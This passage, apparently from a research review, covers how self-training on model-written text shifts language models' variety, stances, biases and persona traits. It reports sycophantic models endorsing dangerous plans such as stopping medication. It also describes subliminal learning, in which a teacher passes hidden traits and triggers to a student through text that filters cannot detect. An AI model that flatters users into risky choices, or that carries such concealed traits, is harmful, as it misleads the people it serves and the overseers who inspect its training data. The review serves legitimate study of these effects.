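Liu's loop also used a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words that have already appeared in the text. Srivastava tested the same setting on a small Qwen model trained with restricted sampling. Collision entropy rose by 0.47 bits with the penalty and fell by 1.18 bits without it, so the penalty reversed the apparent direction of change. It works within a text much as a novelty filter works across texts. The penalty can't fully explain Liu's result, because Srivastava's GPT-2 runs had no penalty and still showed more variety in short windows.

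Srivastava found that the direction of change in these entropies did not reliably identify a damaged model. Training GPT-2 on human books also reduced the number of different words and made the most common word less dominant, but it improved the model's predictions. In a matched comparison, an alarm for these two changes together flagged all five damaged self-trained models, but also all five healthy models trained on human text. An alarm based only on the size of the change flagged none of the healthy models but missed two of the damaged ones.

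At temperature 1, the phrase-based measures distinct-2, distinct-3 and self-BLEU barely changed, even though the model had become much worse at predicting real text.

### When the random numbers repeat

Losses of this kind build up over many rounds, but in some experiments researchers have reported repeated phrases taking over within a few. Liu and Han traced such losses to reused random numbers from vLLM, a program for running language models.

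To choose the next token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and picks the token with the largest result. Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.40 and "however" has 0.05. If their random numbers are 1 and 0.05, the results are 0.40 and 1, so vLLM picks "however" over "the". Over many independent draws, each token is still chosen in proportion to its probability.

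Researchers often fix the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random numbers used in sampling, so that they can repeat an experiment. When they give vLLM one seed for a batch of prompts, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same position. Many unrelated texts then get the same token at that position. In one batch, the word "in" appeared at the same position in 262 of 800 texts, compared with about five expected.

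Training on that batch makes the lucky tokens more probable. If the next round uses the same seed, the same tokens are lucky again and appear even more often. In one model, the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts at the start, 16 after one round, 577 after two, and all 800 after three.

Liu and Han separated the two parts of the fault. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were unique in StableLM-2-1.6B's text.

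| Same draws across the batch | Same draws every round | Start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.981 | 0.152 |
| Yes | No | 0.981 | 0.955 |
| No | Yes | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Rapid collapse required both. With both present, seven models from five families fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, but all seven stayed at 0.98 or above when every request had its own seed. Even after the researchers gave the collapsed StableLM model independent draws, its phrase still appeared in 46% of texts.

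The quality filter in these loops didn't stop the collapse. It rejected texts that were too short or repeated their own words too often, but it checked each text separately, so every text could contain the same phrase and still pass. A filter that compared texts with one another would probably have flagged the repetition in the last round, when most four-word sequences were repeats, but probably not in the first, when two texts in 800 shared the phrase.

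Earlier reports of collapse within a few rounds therefore need checking, especially if the researchers used vLLM with a fixed seed. Liu and Han found the fault in one published pipeline, which Kazdan and colleagues used to train a 27-billion-parameter model. In one round of the pipeline's released data, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each, close to the 64 copies that a single faulty call would produce. Liu and Han didn't work out how much the fault affected the published conclusions or check other pipelines.

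Repeated draws are unlikely to explain the losses that Guo and colleagues reported. In Liu and Han's two tests at a temperature of 0.7, models lost variety just as fast over six rounds with independent draws as with repeated ones. Guo and colleagues used that temperature for stories and lower ones for their other tasks. Srivastava's draws changed every round, so this explanation does not apply to that study.

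Three of the eight models became incoherent even with the fault removed and the draws independent. Granite-3.3-2B ended up producing long runs of brackets and punctuation in 93% of its texts, but more than 99% of its four-word sequences were unique.

### Why a wording check can miss a stronger manner

A few words that recur in every answer can make a style recognisable. Suppose two 50-word answers about the driver charge both contain "however, some argue that", followed later by "perhaps", "moreover" and "therefore", and share nothing else. Their longest common subsequence has seven words, so their ROUGE-L score is 2 × 7 / (50 + 50) = 0.14. A filter with the usual threshold of 0.7 would keep both, along with a thousand more built the same way. Each answer would add new nouns and verbs to the vocabulary count, but the connectives, and the style they create, would stay the same.

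Liu's GPT-2 results show this combination most clearly, with more connectives and hedges in each text and a higher type-token ratio. Liu counted features but didn't ask readers whether they could recognise the style. This style could also mislead a stance classifier, as growing politeness could, if the classifier labels hedged openings such as "some argue" as neutral.

These results may not apply to current assistants. The models in these experiments had at most four billion parameters, and most were base models, which continue a passage instead of answering a user. An assistant gets much of its manner from curated examples and preference training, which could hold its style steady or push it in another direction. None of the training loops included a filter that compared new texts with earlier ones, so the experiments don't show whether such a filter would slow the growth of connectives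 and hedges.

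## How does one pass of training on model-written text change stances?

Two studies directly measured models' stances as they learned from a dataset, which counts of connectives and question marks can't do. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular collections of model-written answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used datasets whose mix of opinions they controlled. The trained models had not written any of these datasets, although some of the reinforcement learning used their own responses. The results therefore describe one step of a self-training loop, in which a model picks up a dataset's opinions.

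### Imitation sets stances early

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, each with three to eight billion parameters, and saved copies at regular intervals. They gave each copy the 550 questions in V-PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each copy answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

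The researchers calculated drift magnitude and drift time for each stance on a topic. Drift magnitude is the change in the stance's average probability between the start and end of training. Drift time is the fraction of training that passes before that average comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value.

The two datasets moved Llama-3-3B in different directions on immigration.

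| | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Mostly a model, starting from 175 human-written tasks | Real users |
| Source of answers | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 |
| Training examples | 46,801 | 255,751 |
| Most common stance in examples on the 11 topics | Support, 67% | Neutral, 72% |
| Main change in Llama-3-3B on immigration | Support, +0.15 | Neutral, +0.38 |

The WildChat change had a drift time of 0.09, so neutral answers were close to their peak after 9% of the training. Many of these neutral answers were probably refusals rather than explanations of both sides. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% declined to take a position and 38% gave a balanced answer.

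Bhatia and colleagues interpret Alpaca's 67% support as the agreeable tone common in synthetic data. It doesn't show a political leaning, because the topics include both the death penalty and action on climate change. Both datasets exist to make models better at following instructions, not to teach either stance.

### Why Alpaca doesn't test the filter

Alpaca's developers built it with the *Self-Instruct* method, which screens instructions for repeated wording. The dataset therefore passed a lexical novelty filter and still leaned heavily towards one stance. That fits hidden narrowing, but the comparison with WildChat can't show what the filter contributed. The two datasets also differ in size, in who wrote the prompts and in which model wrote the answers, and any of these could explain the different stances. Text-davinci-003 might have produced just as much support without a filter.

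For a proper test, researchers would apply the filter to one copy of an unfiltered pool of generated examples and delete the same number of examples at random from another copy. They would then train the same base model on each copy and compare the stances. Neither study did this. Bhatia and colleagues also measured shifts in the average stance, which don't show how varied the answers to any one question were.

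### When preference training moves stances

After the imitation stage, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two standard sets of preference pairs, using DPO, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and SimPO (simple preference optimization). PPO trains a separate model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring responses while staying close to its starting point. SimPO resembles DPO but needs no reference copy of the model, and its training signal weakens once the preferred response outscores the rejected one by a set margin.

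The paper's conclusion that standard preference data causes little or no drift is too strong for some of its own results. With one standard set, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, both more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. Most of the other changes were smaller.

In most of the standard pairs, the preferred and rejected responses differed in length, tone or style but took nearly the same stance. To test the effect of a real difference in stance, the researchers had a Qwen model answer 9,453 prompts twice, once on each side, and always marked the same side as preferred. The table shows how far the preferred stance rose in Llama-3-3B after it had trained on WildChat.

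| Topic and preferred side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards but only partly shifts it towards a stance it doesn't favour. The immigration results fit this, but the abortion results don't, because opposition rose by 0.90 from a very low level. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. But PPO raised opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 0.54 in another of their models, so the penalty doesn't reliably prevent stances from shifting.

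In self-training with DPO, a judge that regularly prefers one side could therefore reverse the balance of a model's answers on a topic in a single pass.

### Rewording the question, fixing the opinion

Measuring amplification requires knowing how far the training data lean, so Liu and colleagues set the lean themselves. They took questions from the OpinionQA polls on which two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They put half the questions into the training data (the covered questions) and held back the rest (the uncovered questions).

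They turned each covered question into 25 versions by having a model write five paraphrases and then swapping words for synonyms. This gave 2,500 training examples from the 100 covered questions on party. From these examples, they made 11 datasets with the same prompts but different answers. The share of answers that came from the Democratic majority rose in steps of ten percentage points, from 0% in the first dataset to 100% in the last.

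Any score based on the wording of the prompts would be the same for all 11 datasets. A filter would not have corrected the imbalance. Two rewordings of one question are "Please select the statement that more closely reflects your own views" and "Which statement comes closer to expressing your personal opinion?" They have 11 and nine words and share two words in the same order, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.20 and the *Self-Instruct* filter would keep both. A synonym version, "Please elect the statement that more nearly reflects your personal views", scores 0.73 against the first, so the filter would remove it. Removing such versions would shrink the dataset but leave the balance of opinion roughly unchanged, because the filter doesn't use the answers.

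### Agreement and amplification

The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match group 1, among the answers that match either group:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives group 1's and group 2's most common answer, and p is group 1's share of the training data. The amplification score is agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5.

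Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic. On 100 questions, the trained model gives the Democratic answer 78 times, the Republican answer 20 times and some other answer twice. Its agreement score is 78/98, or 0.80, and its amplification score is 0.80 − 0.70, or 0.10. A model that matched its data exactly would have an amplification score of zero.

Liu and colleagues trained three base models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. Every training path began with SFT, and some continued with DPO, GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or both. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, here eight, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. When a path had several stages, the earlier ones used balanced data and only the last used the unbalanced mixture.

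The table averages the amplification scores over the three models and three pairs of groups, in percentage points. The highest possible average is 25.

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

The five paths amplified the imbalance on covered questions in 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and groups. Llama trained by SFT on data that was 60% Democratic had an agreement score of 0.72. The models also leaned towards the majority on uncovered questions, but usually by less than the data did, so most scores there were negative.

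### How much of this is real amplification?

Part of the effect comes from the scoring, because Liu and colleagues recorded only the model's most probable option. A model that had perfectly learned a 60–40 split on every question would give the 60% answer every time and score 1.0. The same bias arises in Taori and Hashimoto's example, where the model labels every woman a nurse.

The researchers repeated the analysis with the full distribution of probabilities and still found amplification, though less of it. But the revised agreement score, like the original, can count a faithful copy as amplification, because it compares the model with real survey answers, which were often similar across the groups. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options. A model that trained on 60% Democratic answers and copied that share exactly would choose the first option 60%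 of the time. That is further from the Republicans' 45% than the Democrats' own 55%, so the revised score would be 1.0.

Answer confidence provides better evidence that DPO removes variety. It is 1 minus the ratio of the option probabilities' entropy to its maximum, so it is 0 for an even spread and 1 when a single option gets all the probability. After training on a 50–50 mixture, average confidence was below 0.25 with SFT alone, about 0.7 with SFT and DPO, and above 0.9 with SFT, DPO and GRPO. On a question with two options, 0.7 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5. These models gave nearly fixed answers to many individual questions but still had agreement scores near 0.5, because their answers matched one group on some questions and the other group on the rest.

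### Reasoning and the order of training

Amplification largely disappeared when the models learned to write out their reasoning before choosing an option. Agreement then stayed close to the share in the data, although a larger majority still produced a stronger lean. After writing its reasoning, a model gave almost all the probability to one option, so any variety in its answers to a single question would have to come from different lines of reasoning. The researchers generated only one per question.

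The order of DPO and GRPO made a large difference. GRPO learns from differences in reward among the eight answers, so it learns little when all eight are the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the answers so uniform that a later GRPO stage has little to learn from. The model started the last stage balanced and barely changed during it, so if they are right, its low score of 4.4 doesn't mean that this path is good at preserving balance.

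Further experiments support this reading. The researchers gave copies of Llama different political leans, then tried to bring them back to an equal balance. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data worked for all 11 copies. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and correcting the strongest leans required a clear majority of opposing answers. With DPO followed by GRPO, four of the 11 Llama copies and eight OLMo copies never reached balance, whatever mixture the final stage used.

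Most of the main findings held when the set-up changed. The imbalance still grew when general knowledge questions outnumbered the opinion questions by five to one, and when training began from models that already followed instructions. But in most cases, reversing the order of the answer options reversed the effect of the data, so a model that had trained on more Democratic answers gave fewer of them. The models had apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers as well as, or instead of, certain opinions. This weakens the claim that they acquired political values, and it may explain some of the lean on questions the training data did not cover.

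### Passing on a lean through maths and trivia

The datasets above contained opinions that a stance classifier could have found. Liu and colleagues also tested whether a lean can pass through text that contains no opinions. They selected pairs of Llama models that leaned towards opposite groups and had each model answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, one on pronouns and common sense, one on general knowledge, and one on school mathematics. They then trained smaller student models to imitate these teachers' answers, a process called distillation, and compared the agreement scores of students whose teachers had opposite leans.

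| Model | Gap on covered questions | Gap on uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The students' gaps were small but consistently in the direction of their teachers' leans. On covered questions, the students kept between 2% and 9% of their teachers' gap, measured in percentage points. At these rates, a lean that could pass only through such text would lose more than 90% of its strength each time it passed from teacher to student.

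Option numbers could again explain some of the transfer. On the common-sense test, which has two numbered options, some teachers chose "1" for 13% of questions and others for 95%. A student could have copied its teacher's habit and carried it to the opinion questions. But transfer also occurred with the general knowledge test, which uses letters, and with mathematics, which the teachers answered in their own words.

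### Subliminal learning

A more extreme form of this transfer is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from text with no related meaning. Cloud and colleagues discovered it, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as pandas.
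2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, and a filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction, trains on the sequences.
4. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student whose numbers came from a teacher without the instruction.

Students often came to prefer the teacher's animal, though a few of the Qwen students became less likely to name it. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him as its favourite in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Ministral model.

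*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats this as one case of covert influence, in which training data pass on a bias that a human reader or a model acting as judge can barely detect, if at all. When Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

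Ordinary prose can carry traits too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer everyday instructions from the Alpaca collection. They removed every item that mentioned counting or spelling. A student model trained on the remaining answers improved at counting letters from 27% to 44%, and the student reached 60% in a version that trained only some parts of the models. A control student trained on the original model's answers didn't improve.

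Dubiński and colleagues also tried a student from another model family, Nemotron, and its score did not improve meaningfully. Cloud and colleagues had likewise found that the trait passes on only when teacher and student come from the same base model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) proposes that this is because imitation moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and models with nearby weights share behaviours that never appear in the text. A self-training loop always meets the shared-base condition, because every teacher and student descends from the same model.

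The condition may have exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits transferred between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. That might help explain why Liu and colleagues found some transfer from Llama to Qwen and OLMo.

### How fragile is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the main objection in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model with less compute by freezing its original weights and training a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on the rank. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low or high ones, and absent when they trained all of the model's weights.

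The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the fixed text that comes before a conversation. One Qwen student was trained by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about a favourite animal. With Qwen's usual prompt, it mentioned them in fewer than 1%, compared with about 9% before training.

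Opinions may be harder for a teacher model to pass on than favourite animals. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models when the teacher's bias came from a prompt, and none for the opinion "AI is superior to humans". The result for that opinion is a better guide to how stances change than results for a preference for owls, although the paper then develops a stronger way of implanting biases in the teacher.

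Together, these limits make subliminal learning an unlikely main cause of a large shift in a model's opinions, especially when a developer retrains all the weights, but they don't rule out smaller effects. Liu and colleagues used LoRA for their distillation, and Dubiński and colleagues used it for all their students, so neither study answers Nief and colleagues' objection. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much the effect matters in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied.

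### What an inspection of the text can miss

A developer worried about political bias might delete every example on a political topic before the next round. All the number sequences and mathematics answers would remain. A lexical novelty filter would also keep most of them if they differed enough from one another, and a stance classifier would have nothing in them to label.

Text that passes on a trait doesn't always look normal. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, a classifier using only word counts perfectly separated a biased teacher's cleaned-up text from the original model's. The teacher's plans averaged 9 to 14 words, while the original model's averaged about 65. But the differences were in format and style, so a reader could tell from them that something had changed, but not what the trait was. The actions in the teacher's text were milder than the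 original model's, so a reader might have expected the student to become more cautious.

Testing the trained model is more direct, but the test has to include prompts that trigger the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on number sequences the teacher wrote. The students answered in French on about 24% of prompts with the women's names that the teacher had seen, and on none of the prompts with men's names or no name.

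## Do opinions, biases and persona traits strengthen over repeated rounds?

Opinions and traits strengthen in some self-training loops and fade in others. A political lean grew in GPT-2 and a gender bias grew in a small Qwen model. But most personas planted in newer models stayed level or faded, unless the training used preference pairs. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the experiments generated text, where each round started and how much change counted as an effect.

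### A political lean in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. This model, generation 0, then wrote its own version of every article. It received the headline and each 64-token block of the original in turn, and wrote 64 tokens to follow each one. The researchers joined these continuations, trained generation 1 on them, and repeated the process up to generation 10. A classifier trained on other articles from the same collection labelled the political lean of each text.

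| Model | Right-leaning articles |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training on the news articles | 46.8% |
| Generation 0 | 53.7% |
| Generation 6, the peak | 67.6% |
| Generation 10, with a tenth of the real articles kept in every round | 41.9% |
| Generation 10, with all earlier data kept | 42.7% |

The share of centrist articles stayed at about 35%, so left-leaning articles must have almost disappeared by generation 6. The range of political leans had narrowed as well as shifted. Wording also changed in an article about Donald Trump's immigration policy. The original used the term "undocumented immigrants", but the generation 0 version used "illegal immigrants", and the generation 4 version called Trump "a man of action".

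GPT-2 always generated the most likely next token, which probably explains much of this. That is an extreme form of sharpening, so whichever lean was most common should have grown. This fits a second experiment in which training began with only centrist articles and the centrist share grew instead, from 72.9% to 88.2%. A fixed pull to the right would not have produced that result.

The second experiment kept a tenth of the real articles in every round. All the preserved articles were centrist, so they pushed the model in the direction it was already moving. Even after ten generations, its output was less uniformly centrist than the human articles. Wang and colleagues take the result as evidence that preserving human text can fail to stop bias from growing, but it mainly shows that the model picks up the lean of the preserved text.

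Choosing the most likely token also made the text repetitive. Generation 0 already repeated whole sentences, and generation 10 was largely incoherent. The classifier was trained on real journalism, so its labels are less reliable on text like this. It labeled generation 0's version of the immigration article centrist with more than 99% confidence, although the researchers saw signs of a shift to the right.

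Wang and colleagues argue that growing bias and declining text quality have different causes. They compared 66 trained versions of GPT-2 and found 3,243 neurons, out of 9,216, whose weights changed along with political lean. Another 1,033 changed along with text quality, and 389 appeared in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 363 neurons by chance, so the overlap is consistent with separate causes. The comparison doesn't show that these neurons cause either change. In the published version, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) add simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error, so sampling error is not a necessary cause.

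### A gender gap in generated biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether self-training strengthens stereotypes about gender and work. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. In the main version of their loop, the model received the first 30 tokens of each biography and wrote the rest. It then trained on these completions and wrote a new set. Each round continued from the previous round's weights, and a little under half of the training text was still human-written.

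To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies and had it choose between the person's profession and a related one. For attorneys the alternative was paralegal, and for nurses it was physician. For each profession, d is the model's accuracy on men's biographies minus its accuracy on women's, in percentage points. The overall gap is:

gap = √(average of d² over the 28 professions)

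Squaring keeps opposite biases from cancelling out. If d were +10 for attorneys and −10 for nurses, the average difference would be 0, but the gap would be 10.

Over five rounds, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38. Some of the largest changes followed stereotypes. The model was 20 points more accurate on male attorneys than on female ones at the start, and 49 points more accurate by the end. For nurses, its advantage on women's biographies grew from 9 to 43 points. A standard measure of lexical diversity changed fairly little in most professions, so tracking it would have done little to reveal these shifts.

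The total gap changed less steadily than the gaps in these two examples. It jumped from 15.9 to 20.4 in the fourth round, mostly because of physicians and interior designers, whose gaps shrank again in the fifth. For people who work as models, the bias changed direction, from 21 points in favour of women's biographies to 24 points in favour of men's. The steady trends for attorneys and nurses are more convincing than any single change in the total.

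### Does the bias appear before the damage?

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model shows serious damage. One sign of damage is a lower score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects such as law and medicine, where guessing scores 25%. As a control, they also kept training the model on the original human biographies. The table starts from the model that both versions shared.

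| Further rounds | Gap, self-written text | MMLU, self-written text | Gap, human text | MMLU, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 11.3 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Only the first round supports their conclusion. In that round, the gap rose by 2.7 points while MMLU barely changed. The gap then stayed level through the third round while MMLU fell to 35.5, more than a third of the way down to the score expected from guessing. The largest increase in the gap came after that, so a developer who tracked MMLU would have noticed a problem before the worst of the bias appeared.

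Perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 over the same five rounds, but this is weak evidence that the model was not degrading. The researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the improvement shows only that this text became easier for the model to predict.

After four further rounds in the human-text control, MMLU scores had fallen almost as far as with self-written text, but the gap had not grown. This better supports a different conclusion, that repeated training on biographies of either kind probably caused most of the lost knowledge, while the self-written text widened the gap. The control also weakens another of the study's results, because the model's tendency to find women's biographies more predictable than men's grew almost as much in four rounds of human text (from 0.093 to 0.103) as in four rounds of self-written text (from 0.093 to 0.106).

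The best evidence that bias can appear before MMLU falls comes from a version that restarted from the same model every round. After one round, the gap had risen to 17.5 while MMLU was unchanged at 42.2. After five rounds, the gap was 17.9 and MMLU was 39.1, so nearly all the increase in the gap came in the first round.

Severe damage can also make a model look less biased. In another continuing version, the prompt contained three complete human biographies as examples instead of an opening to continue. The gap rose to 18.8 by the second round, then fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model's MMLU score was 24.6, no better than guessing.

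### Planted traits mostly hold steady or fade

Roe and colleagues planted seven traits in Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models by training each model on a small set of examples. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each resulting "seed model" and every later model showed the trait in answers to 12 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification only if the average rating in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

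In the SFT experiments, most of which restarted from the original model every round, traits usually held steady or faded. With 250 or 1,000 self-written examples per round, the bliss persona stayed at about the same strength, and with enough planted examples it lasted for at least 20 rounds. Smaller datasets gave erratic results. The "lucky" trait, a superstitious optimism, grew stronger when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 self-written ones per round, but it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round when they planted it with 26.

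The pattern was similar when the models wrote free-form documents instead of answering users. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. In the clearest cases, the trait grew with 30 documents per round but held steady or faded with 50.

The researchers then reran SFT experiments that had shown amplification, using new random seeds. They either kept the original seed model or trained a new one.

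| Trait | Amplified again, same seed model | Amplified again, new seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss, lucky and pessimism about NVIDIA stock | 2 of 70 | 1 of 70 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Amplification may be less fragile than the results with new seed models make it look. Increasing the planted examples of hopelessness from 14 to 16 was enough to raise the seed model's rating from above 5 to above 40. Many of the new seed models never picked up the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. When a model did pick up hopelessness, the trait grew again in most reruns.

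Amplification in these experiments usually damaged the writing. The "lucky" model ended up producing mostly emojis, and a "hopeless" one repeated apologies. The sycophantic models were a partial exception. They fell into repetitive praise but remained fluent enough to endorse dangerous plans, such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

Subliminal traits, which pass from model to model through seemingly unrelated text, also weaken over repeated rounds. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed three chains of models for ten generations. After a large drop in the first step, each generation kept an average of 86% of the previous one's trait behaviour up to the fifth generation, and 93% after that. At those rates, the tenth generation would show about 38% of the first generation's behaviour. The trait's trace in the models' activations faded more slowly,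 to about 77%. According to the paper, ten generations are too few to tell whether such a trait eventually disappears or settles at a low level.

### When preference training strengthens a trait

DPO gave very different results when each round continued from the previous model's weights and favoured the newest model's answers over the original's. Roe and colleagues found that bliss and lucky grew strongly, in some runs to an extreme, and misanthropy grew moderately. Misalignment, which they planted with examples of risky financial advice, hardly grew.

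When every round restarted from the original model, the trait grew stronger in only one configuration, which combined a constant learning rate with a larger dataset. Even there, it stopped growing after the second round.

Continuing from earlier weights isn't enough to strengthen a trait. A model that repeatedly trained on its own documents without restarting showed no significant amplification. The contrast between preferred and rejected answers also matters, but it can be small. Traits still grew when the rejected answers came from a model just one round older than the one that wrote the preferred answers.

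The researchers also measured how predictable the models' wording was, using the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible choices for each next token:

branching factor = exp(average of −ln p over the tokens in an answer)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. If every token were one of three equally likely choices, the branching factor would be 3. In the DPO runs where lucky grew stronger, the branching factor at first rose along with the persona, so the wording became less predictable. It later fell sharply in three runs, which also became much less coherent.

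This is close to hidden narrowing, since a developer who checked only for repetitive wording might have thought the model was becoming more varied. The match is inexact because the branching factor measures uncertainty about the next token, not how much whole answers differ, and the trait score is an average, which doesn't measure spread. However, an average close to the maximum leaves little room for answers without the trait.

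Coherence ratings stayed fairly high in most of these runs, but the sentences became much shorter by the fourth round. One late bliss answer reads "You're not broken. You're not failing." and continues in short, soothing fragments. A simple check on sentence length could therefore detect a change that coherence ratings don't reflect.

The set-up is a harsh test because it assumes that users always prefer the newest model's answers. Real users disagree, and as the researchers acknowledge, they may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme. The experiments also used only 40 to 160 preference pairs per round, on a model with four billion parameters.

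### Why the results differ

Training a model on its own output doesn't necessarily strengthen its opinions, biases or persona traits. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) points out that if the training data are exact samples of the model's output, the expected gradient is zero, so on average training doesn't push the model in any direction. A consistent trend over repeated rounds must therefore have another cause.

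| Experiment | Where the tendency came from | Possible cause of growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Already in GPT-2 | Always choosing the likeliest token | Right-leaning share rose by 14 points, then levelled off |
| Proskurina and colleagues, continuing | Existing associations | Human openings that often reveal gender | Gap rose by 6 points over five rounds |
| Proskurina and colleagues, restarting | Existing associations | The same openings | Gap rose by 4 points in one round, then changed little overall |
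| Roe and colleagues, SFT | Planted | None built in | Mostly level or fading |
| Roe and colleagues, continuing DPO | Planted | Contrast between newer and older answers | Often strong growth |

The explanation for the gender gap is the least certain. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 sharpens the model's output slightly. The human openings probably matter more, because they often contain "he" or "she" and the model then completes each life story with whatever it associates with that gender.

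The effect of restarting from the original model also depends on where a tendency came from. The original Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models mostly lacked the planted personas, so every restart pulled the new model back towards ordinary behaviour. GPT-2's political lean and Qwen2.5's gender associations existed before the loop began, so a restart would restore them. This fits the prediction from iterated learning that a chain of learners drifts towards the learners' prior. A planted trait is therefore a poor substitute for a natural lean when testing whether self-training narrows a model's views.

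The studies also set different standards for what counts as growth. GPT-2's right-leaning share rose by 13.9 points between generation 0 and its peak. Under the 15-point rule that Roe and colleagues used, a trait score that rose this much would not count as amplification. A percentage of articles and an average rating aren't directly comparable, but the rule could still miss changes large enough to worry a developer. But a lower threshold would have counted more random variation as growth, a real danger with only 12 prompts per trait.

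Model size is a less convincing explanation. The two studies that found growing bias used models with at most half a billion parameters, but the imitation experiments on planted traits gave similarly erratic results in models of very different sizes, including one with 70 billion parameters. No study tested the same natural political lean in both small and large models, so size could still matter for opinions.

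### A loop that runs through users

A model can also influence its future training data by changing what its users think. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from new user data. They call the result lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while alternatives fade.

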